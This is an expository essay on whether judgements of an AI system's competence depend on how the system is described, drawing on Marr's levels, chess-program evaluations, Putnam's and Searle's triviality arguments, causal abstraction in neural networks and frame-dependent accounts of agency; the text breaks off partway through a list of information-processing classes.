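# Whether judgements of an AI system's competence depend on how the system is described

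## What is meant by competence and by a level of description

An AI system's competence is what it can do, such as play chess, add numbers or carry out a research project. People who have watched the same system often disagree about its competence, and some of these disagreements come from describing the system or its task in different ways. For example, a chess program can be described as a player that is good at chess. It can also be described as a set of instructions, each of which does something like compare two numbers or copy a value in memory, and none of which plays chess.

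In that case it is obvious which description suits which purpose, but other cases are less obvious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats talk of a machine's beliefs as a stance that people take because it predicts well. He once heard a designer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, even though nothing in the program amounted to a rule about bringing out the queen.

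*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes two ways a chess program could come to bring its queen out too early. In the first, the program considers moving the queen only when it finds no acceptable move among its lower-rated pieces. Its routine for scoring moves puts a lot of weight on aggression, which suits the middle game, but few opening moves are aggressive, so nearly all of them score badly and the program turns to the queen far too soon. In the second, the cause lies partly outside the program. Good opponents answer its weak opening tactics in much the same way each time, and the queen then has to come out to protect the knights. Anyone who watches the games can spot the habit, but someone who reads only the code could easily miss it, and in the second case would also have to know how opponents reply.

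### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) defined competence as a speaker-hearer's knowledge of a language, and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would reflect competence directly only in an ideal speaker, free of memory limits, distraction and error. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer the underlying system from it.

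For Chomsky, competence is a body of knowledge. Writers on AI tend to use the word more broadly to mean what a system can do, and treat "ability" and "capability" as synonyms. Performance is what the system does on a given occasion and under given conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adopt this broader sense and hold roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

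The gap between the two can be large. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Ku, Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the number 30 appearing more often in ordinary text, since the model does better when the answer is a likely piece of text. An examiner who used only lists of 30 letters and one who used only lists of 29 would reach opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4 can count, even though both scored its answers correctly.

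A rigid answer format can also hide an ability. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a model that fails a test because it cannot reply in the required form, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the relevant competence. In their view, a single failure or success does not prove whether a model has a capacity.

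The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because anyone attached to a system can attribute its every failure to performance rather than competence. Chomsky limited this by specifying what he meant to set aside, such as memory limits and slips of attention. It is less clear what should be set aside for a language model. The wording of the question probably should be. The amount of text the model can take in at once is harder to classify, because it resembles a memory limit, which would make it a condition of performance, but is also a fixed property of the model.

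### Levels of description

A level of description is the vocabulary and amount of detail used to describe a system. One can describe a computer in terms of its circuits, the algorithm it runs or the task it carries out. The best-known set of levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book on vision, he distinguished three levels and explained them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

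The top level is the task, meaning what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register's task is addition, which Marr derived from what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, whatever numerals the machine uses. The middle level is the algorithm and the way the machine represents its inputs and outputs. A register might use Arabic numerals, start with the rightmost digits and carry. The bottom level is the physical device. A child doing the sum on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register, though the two are physically very different.

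Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". The hardware makes some algorithms more convenient than others, but a wide choice remains at each level, so one can infer rather little about the circuits from the task. One also usually can't derive the higher-level description from the parts alone. In Marr's example of a bottle of gas, nobody states the temperature and pressure by writing an equation for every particle. These are properties of an enormous collection of particles, and physicists try to show that the large-scale and small-scale descriptions are consistent in principle.

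Marr also thought that some well-known objections confused the levels. One was that a brain cannot be like a computer, because brains work in parallel and computers work step by step. Marr answered that this is a difference between algorithms, and that anything programmed in parallel can be rewritten to run serially, so the difference gives no reason to think a computer could not perform the same tasks. The computer scientist Terry Winograd raised another objection, that Chomsky's grammar could not be made to run on a computer. In Marr's view, the grammar specifies what the structure of a sentence is, and how anyone works out that structure is a separate question. Marr roughly equated Chomsky's competence with his own top level. The match is only rough because Chomsky's performance also includes things like stopping in the middle of an utterance, which are not part of an algorithm for parsing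 sentences.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. Their top level is the training objective, which for these models is mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The next level is the representations and processes that the model has learned, followed by the weights and units of the network. Starting with the training objective is reasonable because it is the one thing about the model that its makers wrote down explicitly. But a user who asks for a sum has a different task in mind, and could just as well put addition at the top.

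The number of levels can also vary. In an earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr listed four, with an extra one for the particular mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, has five, because it splits Marr's physical level into a system's internal causal structure, the functions of an organism and the organism's coupling to its environment. These distinctions might matter a great deal for questions about consciousness, but they are hardly needed to describe a cash register.

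### Five choices behind a verdict

Even after someone has chosen a level of description, the claim "this program is good at chess" is imprecise. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared a dozen chess programs and variants, and their results show how much a judgement of competence can depend on details the claim omits. One of the programs was their own neural network, which has 270 million parameters and chooses moves without explicitly searching through future positions. Most of the figures below are Elo ratings, which summarise a player's results in one number.

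One choice is the system boundary, which sets what counts as part of the system. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, combines neural networks with a search through possible continuations. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, the network that proposes moves was rated 1777 by itself, the network that estimates who is winning was rated 1992 by itself, and AlphaZero with search was rated 2470. On the usual Elo formula, AlphaZero with search would take about 98% of the points against the move-proposing network alone. The same question arises for a language model and its harness, the software that feeds the model inputs, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Van Duijn and colleagues mention the cooperative card game Hanabi, where models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once steps for reasoning and checking were added.

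The problem space consists of the states, permitted moves, costs and goals used to define a task. Even in chess, where these seem obvious, the state has to include earlier positions, because a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. A move that looks excellent on the current board can therefore turn a win into a draw. AlphaZero received the full record of the game. The network built by Ruoss and colleagues received only a standard description of the current position, without the earlier moves, so they needed a workaround for repetitions. Without it, an observer could describe the resulting draws as bad chess or as good play at a slightly different game that has no repetition rule.

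Evaluations also differ in grain, the size of the unit that an evaluator scores. Ruoss and colleagues scored single moves, by whether the program picked the move that the engine Stockfish rated best, and also puzzles, where the program had to produce a whole sequence. Suppose a program finds the right move 95% of the time, with each move independent of the rest. It would get through a sequence of four moves about 81% of the time and a sequence of forty about 13%. Real errors are not independent, and a single error often doesn't lose the game, but a system can still score well on each step and poorly on the whole task.

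The success criterion is the rule that says which outcomes count as doing the task, and how reliably they must occur. For the puzzles, the program's moves had to match the stored solution exactly, so a different sequence would have counted as a failure even if it also won. By that rule the 270-million-parameter network and AlphaZero with search were almost level, at 95.4% and 95.6%. In the tournament, where what counted was the result of the game, they were 171 points apart. (The comparison changes the grain as well as the criterion, so one cannot say how much of the gap is due to either.)

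Finally, the background conditions are everything about the occasion that is not part of the system or the task. The network had a rating of 2299 against other programs on the website Lichess and 2895 against humans there. These ratings come from different pools of opponents, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in the rating scale rather than in how well the network played. Stockfish's rating also changed with the conditions, from 2711 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move to 2935 with 1.5 seconds for the whole position. A position has about 30 legal moves on average, so the total time was about the same, and the difference comes from how the engine could use it.

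The choice of what counts as part of the system overlaps with the choice of conditions under which it operates. An evaluator may treat AlphaZero's search as part of the system or as a condition under which the network operates. Harding and Sharadin count even the software that turns text into a language model's input as a background condition, and they regard where to draw the line as largely a matter of convention.

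### Three claims about dependence

People draw three different conclusions from cases like these, and often run them together:

1. A claim about competence is incomplete until somebody has stated the boundary, problem space, grain, criterion and conditions.
2. Different claims about one system can be true at different levels of description.
3. There is no fact about a system's competence apart from an observer's interpretation.

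"AlphaZero is strong at chess" is incomplete in a fairly modest way, because it leaves out what AlphaZero includes and whom it is playing. Whether the claim is true has a definite answer once somebody adds that it is about the move-proposing network alone, playing whole games in that particular tournament. An ability of this kind is description-relative, meaning that the question of whether a system has it has a definite answer only once the five choices are made. After that, the answer depends on the games. Each pair of programs in the tournament played 400 of them, and nobody's interest in the outcome could have changed a rating of 1777 to 2470.

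It is also easy to accept that several descriptions can be true together. The chess program does bring its queen out early, and no instruction tells it to. These statements contradict each other only if the first is read as a claim about the instructions. Similarly, the gas in Marr's bottle has a temperature although no single particle in it has one, and few people conclude that temperature depends on the observer.

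The claim that competence is observer-relative is stronger. It means that competence depends on somebody's interests or interpretation, so that no answer holds independently of observers. Convention plays a part in the five choices, but choosing a question by convention does not make its answer conventional. One can therefore accept that competence claims are incomplete as they stand, and that they can be true at several levels, without accepting that competence is observer-relative. The stronger claim needs a further premise about interpretation. A chess program is physically a pattern of changing voltages, and somebody has to read part of that pattern as a knight before there is any move to score. If nothing in the machine favours that reading over its rivals, competence would still depend on an observer even after all five choices were settled.

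## A wall said to run a word processor: can any system be described as competent?

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the philosopher John Searle argued that nothing in a machine's physics makes one description of what it computes more correct than another. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because some pattern in the movements of its vast number of molecules must match the program's formal structure. A big enough wall would then be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

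Searle reached this conclusion from the usual definition of a computer, which is based on the Turing machine, a mathematical model that reads and writes 0s and 1s. In a laptop, the 0s and 1s are voltages that engineers have agreed to count as such. Cogs or water pipes could also serve, provided somebody could treat their states as symbols. A carburettor, by contrast, is defined by a particular physical effect, so it can be made only from some materials. If a computer is anything whose states one can treat as 0s and 1s, then everything is a computer. A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone describes it as a pump, but computational states, in Searle's phrase, are "assigned to the physics".

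A chip can add only if some of its voltages stand for numbers. If a wall could also add under a suitable interpretation of its physical states, the ability would seem to come from the interpretation rather than from the chip.

### Putnam's rock

Searle did not work out the wall's pattern in detail. Hilary Putnam had published a detailed construction two years earlier, in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and David Chalmers goes through it before replying in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam's machines are finite-state automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and a rule that gives the next state. His example alternates between two states, A and B, and takes no input.

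Suppose that the machine starts in A at 12:00 and changes state once a minute until 12:07. Putnam argued that an ordinary object, such as a rock, is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings act on it like a clock. We can therefore group all the states that a rock passes through in the first of those seven minutes as s1, those in the second minute as s2, and so on up to s7, and no state will belong to two groups. We then define a new state, a, as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and another, b, as being in s2, s4 or s6.

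| Minute starting at | Machine | Rock | New name for the rock's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A | s1 | a |
| 12:01 | B | s2 | b |
| 12:02 | A | s3 | a |
| 12:03 | B | s4 | b |
| 12:04 | A | s5 | a |
| 12:05 | B | s6 | b |
| 12:06 | A | s7 | a |

The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a in step with the machine, so by Putnam's standard it has run the machine. The construction also works for other machines. A machine that went through seven different states would only need different entries in the last column, and for a longer run we can divide the time into more intervals. Putnam concluded that every ordinary object runs every automaton of this kind.

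Chalmers did not rely on the objection that a and b are absurd categories, because he saw no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones. Computers also group many physical states together, since any voltage within a certain range counts as a 1.

### Chalmers's conditions

Chalmers objected instead that the table covers only what actually happened. He requires that whenever an object implementing the machine is in a state paired with A, however it got there, it would go on to a state paired with B. The rock fails this test. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock's molecules would have moved a little differently, and it would probably have entered a state in none of the seven collections. That state is neither a nor b, so the rock would not have gone from A to B. Putnam had argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but Chalmers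 thought he cheated by also using information about everything that acts on the rock during the next minute.

The table also leaves out what the machine would have done on other runs. Suppose the machine has a button and changes state at the end of each minute only if somebody presses it. If somebody presses it every time, the sequence and the table are the same as before. But if nobody had pressed it at 12:03, the machine would have stayed in A, whereas the rock would still have moved on to s4, which the table pairs with B. Many machines also have states that a particular run never reaches. A word processor has a printing routine even if nobody prints anything, but Putnam's method matches nothing in the rock to that routine. The rock matches only one run, which a great many different machines could have produced.

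These requirements are easier to meet than they look, at least for machines without input. Suppose an object has one part that steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, like a clock, and another that stays where it is set, like a dial. One dial setting can stand for the machine's run from state A, and other settings can stand for runs from states the first run never reaches. This pairs the object's states with every state of the machine, and the pairing would hold whatever the conditions. Chalmers concluded that machines without input are too simple to be interesting, because the starting state of each one determines every state that follows.

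Putnam accepted that one cannot pair inputs and outputs with physical events as freely as one can pair internal states. For machines with input, he therefore claimed only that anything with the right input-output behaviour implements the machine. Chalmers found that this is true if the object also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. Each history of inputs leaves the object in a different state, which one can pair with whatever state the machine would be in after the same history. In Chalmers's example, a simple device outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while a more elaborate one works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. With a dial and a record of inputs, the simple device implements the elaborate one by this definition, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

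To exclude such cases, Chalmers treats each state as a list of components, such as the cells of a computer's memory, and requires each component to correspond to a separate region of the object. The regions must be able to vary independently, and for every combination of their states, the object must change as the program prescribes. The prime tester might have a cell for the number it is currently dividing by, and changing that cell would change which division it does next. A device that merely records its inputs has no such region. WordStar has to keep track of the text and the position of the cursor, among other things, so a wall that ran it would need a very large number of regions that affect one another as the program requires. Chalmers thought that Searle's wall almost certainly lacks this structure.

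Chalmers admitted that his definition still lets in some false implementations. If every component of a system stores the previous contents of all the components, the system's states can be paired with those of almost any program. No such system could exist in practice, because with three components, the contents of each would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as long after 100 steps. Chalmers thought the definition should exclude it anyway, and left this as an open problem. He also suspected that the requirement for separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers often move the contents of a memory cell from one place to another.

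### One object, several computations

Even under these conditions, one object can implement several computations. A computer can run several programs at once, or use one program to run another. Chalmers grants that an observer is free to choose among the descriptions, which makes them observer-relative in a weak sense. But whether a description is accurate depends on how the object is built.

A circuit has two input wires, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage means 1, the circuit computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage means 0, the same circuit computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the circuit makes either labelling the correct one. But no fixed labelling of the wires turns it into a circuit that detects whether its inputs differ. Such a detector gives one answer for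 two of the four possible input combinations and the other answer for the remaining two, whereas this circuit gives one answer for three combinations and the other for just one, under any labelling.

Searle expected replies like Chalmers's. He thought a tighter definition of computation, perhaps one that mentioned causal relations between states, could probably block the conclusion that everything runs every program. But he denied that this would help, because somebody would still have to give the states their computational role. The circuit suggests he was partly right, since someone has to choose the labels before it computes AND rather than OR. But the wiring leaves only a few options, which is far less freedom than someone would need to describe a wall as running WordStar.

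Mark Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), answered Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a machine. That dispute is about whether running a program could be enough for having a mind. A mind may depend only on what is actually happening, but competence also depends on what would happen with other inputs. Someone who says that a calculator can add is also saying what it would have displayed if they had pressed other keys, and a match with a single run gives no information about that.

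### The same problem in neural networks

Chalmers's test would be very hard to carry out on a rock or a brain. It is much easier with an artificial neural network, because researchers can record every number inside it, change any of them and see how the output changes. They use these methods to investigate which algorithm a network runs.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a task in which a network receives two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One algorithm for this checks each pair separately and compares the results. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers might show it two circles followed by a star and a moon. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. They then show it an input that begins with a circle and a square, and copy the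 numbers thought to encode whether the first pair matches from that run into the original run. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now answer yes, as though neither pair matched. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

It is hard to know which numbers to swap. Trained networks tend to spread a piece of information over many neurons and to use the same neurons for several pieces, so they often lack the separate regions that Chalmers wanted. In one network trained on the matching task, no set of neurons corresponded to the algorithm's variables. But Geiger and colleagues report that the variables appeared when they treated a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point and rotated the axes.

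A rotation is a fairly mild way to redescribe a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated. They proved that every network then matches every algorithm for the task it solves, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as strings of text do.
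- Every layer of the network keeps different inputs apart.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result resembles the arguments about rocks. Each layer keeps different inputs apart, so its state identifies the input, just as the rock's state identifies the minute. A complicated enough mapping can use that state to look up the value the algorithm's variable should have, then choose activations that produce the required output. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. Such a mapping passes tests about what would happen under interventions, which Putnam's table does not.

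The theorem assumes that the network already solves the task, so it concerns how the network does so. The experiments also included networks that had not been trained on the task. On the matching task, the most complicated mapping was over 80% accurate with a small network whose weights were random. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models. The model reads a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, and it has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match has one internal variable, which represents whether the names come in the same order the second time. With a non-linear mapping, the match was 100% for untrained models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, even with full training. The largest model started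 to learn it only at around training step 3,000, but the match was nearly perfect throughout training.

An untrained model cannot do this task, so the success must come largely from the mapping. The mapping is a neural network that the researchers trained to make the swaps give the right results, and the untrained model preserves enough information about the sentence for the mapping to use. Putnam's table is similar, because whoever filled in the last column already knew which states the machine would go through. An evaluator who concluded from the 100% that the untrained model can pick out Juana would be crediting the model with what the model and the mapping do together.

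### Limits on the mapping

Researchers most often deal with this by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations. With Pythia, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. A good test would seem to behave this way, but Sutter and colleagues could not find a formal justification for that intuition. They recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they recommend trading off a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to set that trade-off. Allowing only linear mappings can also be too strict, since some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a clearly non-linear way.

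A test for whether a system follows a rule can also be too loose. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a language model for an absurd rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The model does not follow this rule, but one direction in the space of its activations separates masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated direction pushes the output towards "is" or "are". A linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation can join the two. Once they are joined, swapping in a feminine subject makes a plural verb more likely, as though the model had been using the rule.

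They found the same problem with a more believable rule in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. In 27 + 64 the units add up to 11, so a person adding on paper carries 1 to the tens. If the model has an internal variable for the carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not reliably produce this effect, but the more flexible mapping could. The researchers then deleted the two dimensions the mapping had picked out, and the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently doesn't need those two dimensions to add. This is not quite conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the model may also represent the carry in some other way.

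Geiger and colleagues would rather judge a mapping by what it predicts. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible mapping, because the mapping in principle lets somebody control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such match explains much. A good explanation of a competence should also predict how the system will handle untested inputs. If the general algorithm explains how a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces, she should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. If she fails, the original test did not establish that she had the general competence.

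The non-linear mappings for Pythia do badly by this standard, because their accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Matches found with linear mappings have done better in at least some cases. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others (2025), in which such matches helped researchers predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira.

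This standard still depends partly on the observer, because people choose which predictions they care about, though they do not decide whether those predictions come true. Geiger and colleagues also expect the right limits on mappings to differ between systems and tasks. Putnam's table offers no predictions because it stops at 12:07, and nobody can use the rock to find out what the machine will do at 12:08. They would have to work that out from the machine's own rule, then look at the rock and add another row.

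## A thermostat: whether pursuing a goal depends on the frame chosen

Being able to do something usually means being able to reach some goal. Sometimes an observer supplies the goal. An engineer who wants a room kept at 20°C can measure how close a thermostat gets, whether or not the thermostat wants anything. But people also judge systems by goals they take to be the systems' own. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, for example, depends on what a model would do if it "tried", and it is hard to see how a model could try without having some kind of goal. If a system's goals depend on how somebody describes it, some judgements of its competence will too.

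Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system has a goal depends on how it is described. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they give four conditions for it, drawn largely from Barandiaran and others (2009). The system must be separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust what it does in pursuit of that goal. They claim that there is no definite answer to whether a system meets any of these conditions until somebody makes a further choice for that condition. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

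### One thermostat under different frames

A thermostat is simple enough to illustrate each of the four conditions, though Abel and colleagues do not apply all four to it. Suppose a box on the wall contains a thermometer, a dial set to 20°C and a switch that turns on a boiler when the room is colder than that.

If we draw the boundary around the box, it is a separate system whose one input is the temperature and whose one output is the switch's position. If we draw it around the whole heating system, the box is only a component. The boundary also affects what the system can do, since the heating system can warm a room and the box alone can't. Abel and colleagues take a similar example from Jiang (2019), in which a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes. We could count the whole network as part of the agent, or only its last few layers, and this choice can affect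 even which policy is best for the agent. One could object that a new boundary picks out a different system, so the verdict on the original system hasn't changed. Abel and colleagues allow that this condition may differ in kind from the others, and they base their argument on all four conditions.

For the source of action, they use a causal test from Kenton and others (2023), which roughly counts a system as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. If someone replaced the boiler with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still close the switch whenever the room got cold, even though this would now cool the room further. In a causal model that includes only the thermostat, the switch and the room, the thermostat is therefore not an agent. It might be one in a model that also includes its design and installation, because an engineer who knew about the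 air conditioner would have wired it the other way round. This second model arguably attributes the engineer's flexibility to the thermostat. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of agency on the same test and excludes thermostats because they can't adapt to a change of this kind.

Whether the thermostat adjusts its behaviour depends on which changes count. It turns the boiler on at 18°C and off at 21°C, so it qualifies if any change of output in response to input is enough. It doesn't qualify if the rule connecting input to output has to change, because its rule stays the same. Since agency requires all four conditions, someone who takes this stricter view will deny that the thermostat is an agent, whatever they think about its goal.

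### Any behaviour fits some goal

The condition about goals is the most important one for competence. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C. If a system has any goal that its behaviour fits, the thermostat has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, and achieves it perfectly. By the same standard, a rock can have the goal of rolling down a hill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. But if having a goal requires the thermostat to behave differently when somebody turns the dial to 18°C, it does not have the 20°C goal.

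The problem is more precise in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out from a system's behaviour what rewards it is pursuing. Russell (1998) and Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. If every action earns zero, no action is better than any other, so whatever the system did was optimal. Even a thermostat that ran the boiler all through July would be optimal by this standard. If we may assign any goal that fits the behaviour, then every system is perfectly competent at something, and calling a system competent gives no information about it.

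The zero reward is consistent with any behaviour, so it is useless for predicting what the system will do next. Researchers usually exclude such rewards by adding a principle, for example that simpler rewards are more likely. Abel and colleagues reply that this principle is itself part of the frame, since it does not come from the behaviour alone.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as "purely philosophical", and they don't define a reference frame mathematically or formally prove that agency depends on one. The weakest step is probably the move from saying that somebody has to choose a frame to saying that the choice is arbitrary. There can be good reasons for preferring one frame to another. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest, following Dennett, that we might prefer the frame that predicts or explains more.

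### Goals as a way of predicting

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett applied this stance even to thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they come to "believe" that the room is warm enough. He held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs.

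Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explained what makes such a description true by comparing it to data compression. Suppose a picture consists of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, the sender can use a much shorter message, such as "ten black, then ten white, and so on", followed by a list of the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has found that description.

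Dennett applied this to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a single rule about their neighbours. A computer built from such cells could play chess. Predicting its next move from the rule alone would mean following a few trillion cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but an observer who knew that the cells were playing chess could look for the best move instead. This method will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less calculation. On this view, describing a system by its goal is justified when doing so gives good predictions with much less calculation than a physical description would need. The biologist Michael Levin has since applied Dennett's approach to systems as simple as sorting algorithms.

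Dennett placed his view between two others, one of which he attributed to the philosopher Richard Rorty, that the patterns exist only in the eyes of the people who see them. Dennett replied by comparing beliefs with astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. Predicting what people will do from their beliefs and desires works much better than chance, which would be hard to explain if the practice were only a convention.

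The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain, a bit like sentences. Dennett thought this requirement was too strict, because many small processes can produce an orderly pattern without any of them containing it. He illustrated this by generating pictures of black bars in two ways. In the first, the program printed sharp bars and then added noise. In the second, it scattered dots more densely around five positions, then repeatedly chose a small group of dots and gave them all the colour of the majority. The second method also produced fairly sharp edges, though nothing in it specified where an edge should be. Similarly, nothing in the chess program specifies its habit of bringing its queen out too early.

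Dennett did leave some choices to the observer. Two people might predict a third person's behaviour about equally well, using different accounts of what she believes. They would sometimes disagree about what she will do next, and each would treat their own mistakes as noise. Dennett thought that in some such cases no deeper fact would settle which account was correct, and the observer would have to choose on practical grounds. The pattern each account describes would still be real, in the sense that someone who bet on it would do better than chance.

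Whether a goal gives the shorter description of a thermostat depends on what we compare it with. "It keeps the room near 20°C" is much shorter than a description of every molecule in the device, but no shorter than "it closes the switch below 20°C", which mentions no goal. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter test, under which we may explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. If a sea animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, we need not say that it wants food. But if it gets food in many different ways, in response to many different signs, the episodes may have nothing in common except that they lead to food. An ordinary thermostat fails this test because one kind of reading always produces one kind of movement. A device that sometimes ran the boiler, sometimes closed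 a window and sometimes opened the blinds to let in the sun might pass.

### Comparing goals with fixed rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between these descriptions into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues, with some allowance for mistakes. The observer works out how probable the system's actual behaviour would have been under each kind of description. If the observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

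P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_device is its probability averaged over all the rules. Averaging stops an observer from explaining everything by inventing a rule afterwards. There may be some rule that fits the behaviour perfectly, but if it is one of a huge number, it starts with only a tiny share of the weight.

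In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. It can be described as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons, or as a device that responds only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. The device can face 24 possible situations, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the path had a probability of about 12 in a million under the agent descriptions and 13 in a billion under the device descriptions. From these, the formula gives a probability of about 99.9% that the triangle is an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the comparison favoured a device by over 200 million to one. The triangle didn't have to be efficient to count as an agent. On one path it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the comparison still favoured an agent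 by about 100,000 to one.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that proposes moves. It can play well without searching ahead, so in one sense it only reacts to the board. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, whereas describing it as wanting to win at Go takes a few words.

They did not run the calculation on a thermostat, but they considered it a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The descriptions also predict the same behaviour in normal use, so watching the thermostat for longer would not help decide between them, but replacing the boiler with an air conditioner might. Under the fixed rule, the thermostat should keep closing the switch when the room is cold, while under the goal, it should stop. If both descriptions allow for mistakes 5% of the time, and the thermostat closes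 the switch at ten cold readings in a row, the evidence favours the fixed rule by 19^10, or about six trillion, to one. This assumes that an agent would know about the air conditioner. An agent that did not would also keep closing the switch, at least at first, so the observer still has to decide what the agent is supposed to know.

The result can depend heavily on such assumptions. In one experiment, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Orseau and colleagues found that the agent description of this path won by roughly 700 trillion to one if agents could change their goals, but the device description won by about a trillion to one if each agent had to keep a single goal. One way of weighting the descriptions could also make nearly everything look like an agent, because it penalised devices for computing time but did not penalise agents for planning. They suggested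 correcting this with an extra penalty for agents. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither kind of description predicted its moves well, because the method only compares the descriptions it is given.

Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective, but two observers who agree on the goals, the rules and the weights must reach the same answer. For paths like the circles, their answers would differ only if they disagreed a great deal about these. The method doesn't help with drawing the boundary, because the observer must identify the system, its inputs and its outputs before using it.

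### Looking inside the system instead

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to Abel's view that it makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. They argue that agency could then no longer serve as an objective feature of anything. They also think that behaviour alone is a poor guide, since the best player at a poker table can lose through bad luck. They propose to look at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes:

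- In Class I, the output follows directly from the present input, without any memory.
- In Class II, an internal state carries traces of past inputs, but the rule that turns input into output stays fixed.
- In Class III, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done.

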